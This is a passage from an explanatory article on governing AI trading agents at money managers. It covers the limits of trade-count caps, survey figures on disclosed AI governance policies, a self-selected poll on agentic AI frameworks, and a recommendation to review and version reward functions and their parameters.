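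This result is theoretical and treats every gain and loss as the same size. A limit on the number of trades gives little protection if a single trade can lose 80% of the fund, so the ban on sold options and limits on position sizes still matter. It may also be hard to know how much a dataset reveals, because news articles and company accounts could together expose losing trades that neither would reveal alone.

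### How many firms have such rules

Few large money managers disclose a formal AI governance policy. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest US money managers. Of the 75 that disclosed using AI, only 24, or 32%, also disclosed a formal governance policy. Some of the others may have a policy they didn't mention, and the count includes AI tools that aren't used to manage portfolios.

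Their figure for agents is more striking but much less reliable. In a LinkedIn poll in May 2026, 88% of the finance professionals who responded reported no working governance framework for agentic AI. Respondents were self-selected, and the description of the poll doesn't include how many there were. Aldridge and Krawciw think the true share is probably higher, because people interested in AI were more likely to answer. It could also be lower, if people frustrated by their firm's lack of rules were more likely to answer.

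They recommend that firms review, approve and keep past versions of a reward function as they do for any other risk policy. For the pension fund, the same process should also cover the penalty λ, the crash scenarios and the list of tobacco companies, because a programmer who changes any of them changes what the algorithm does with the trustees' money.
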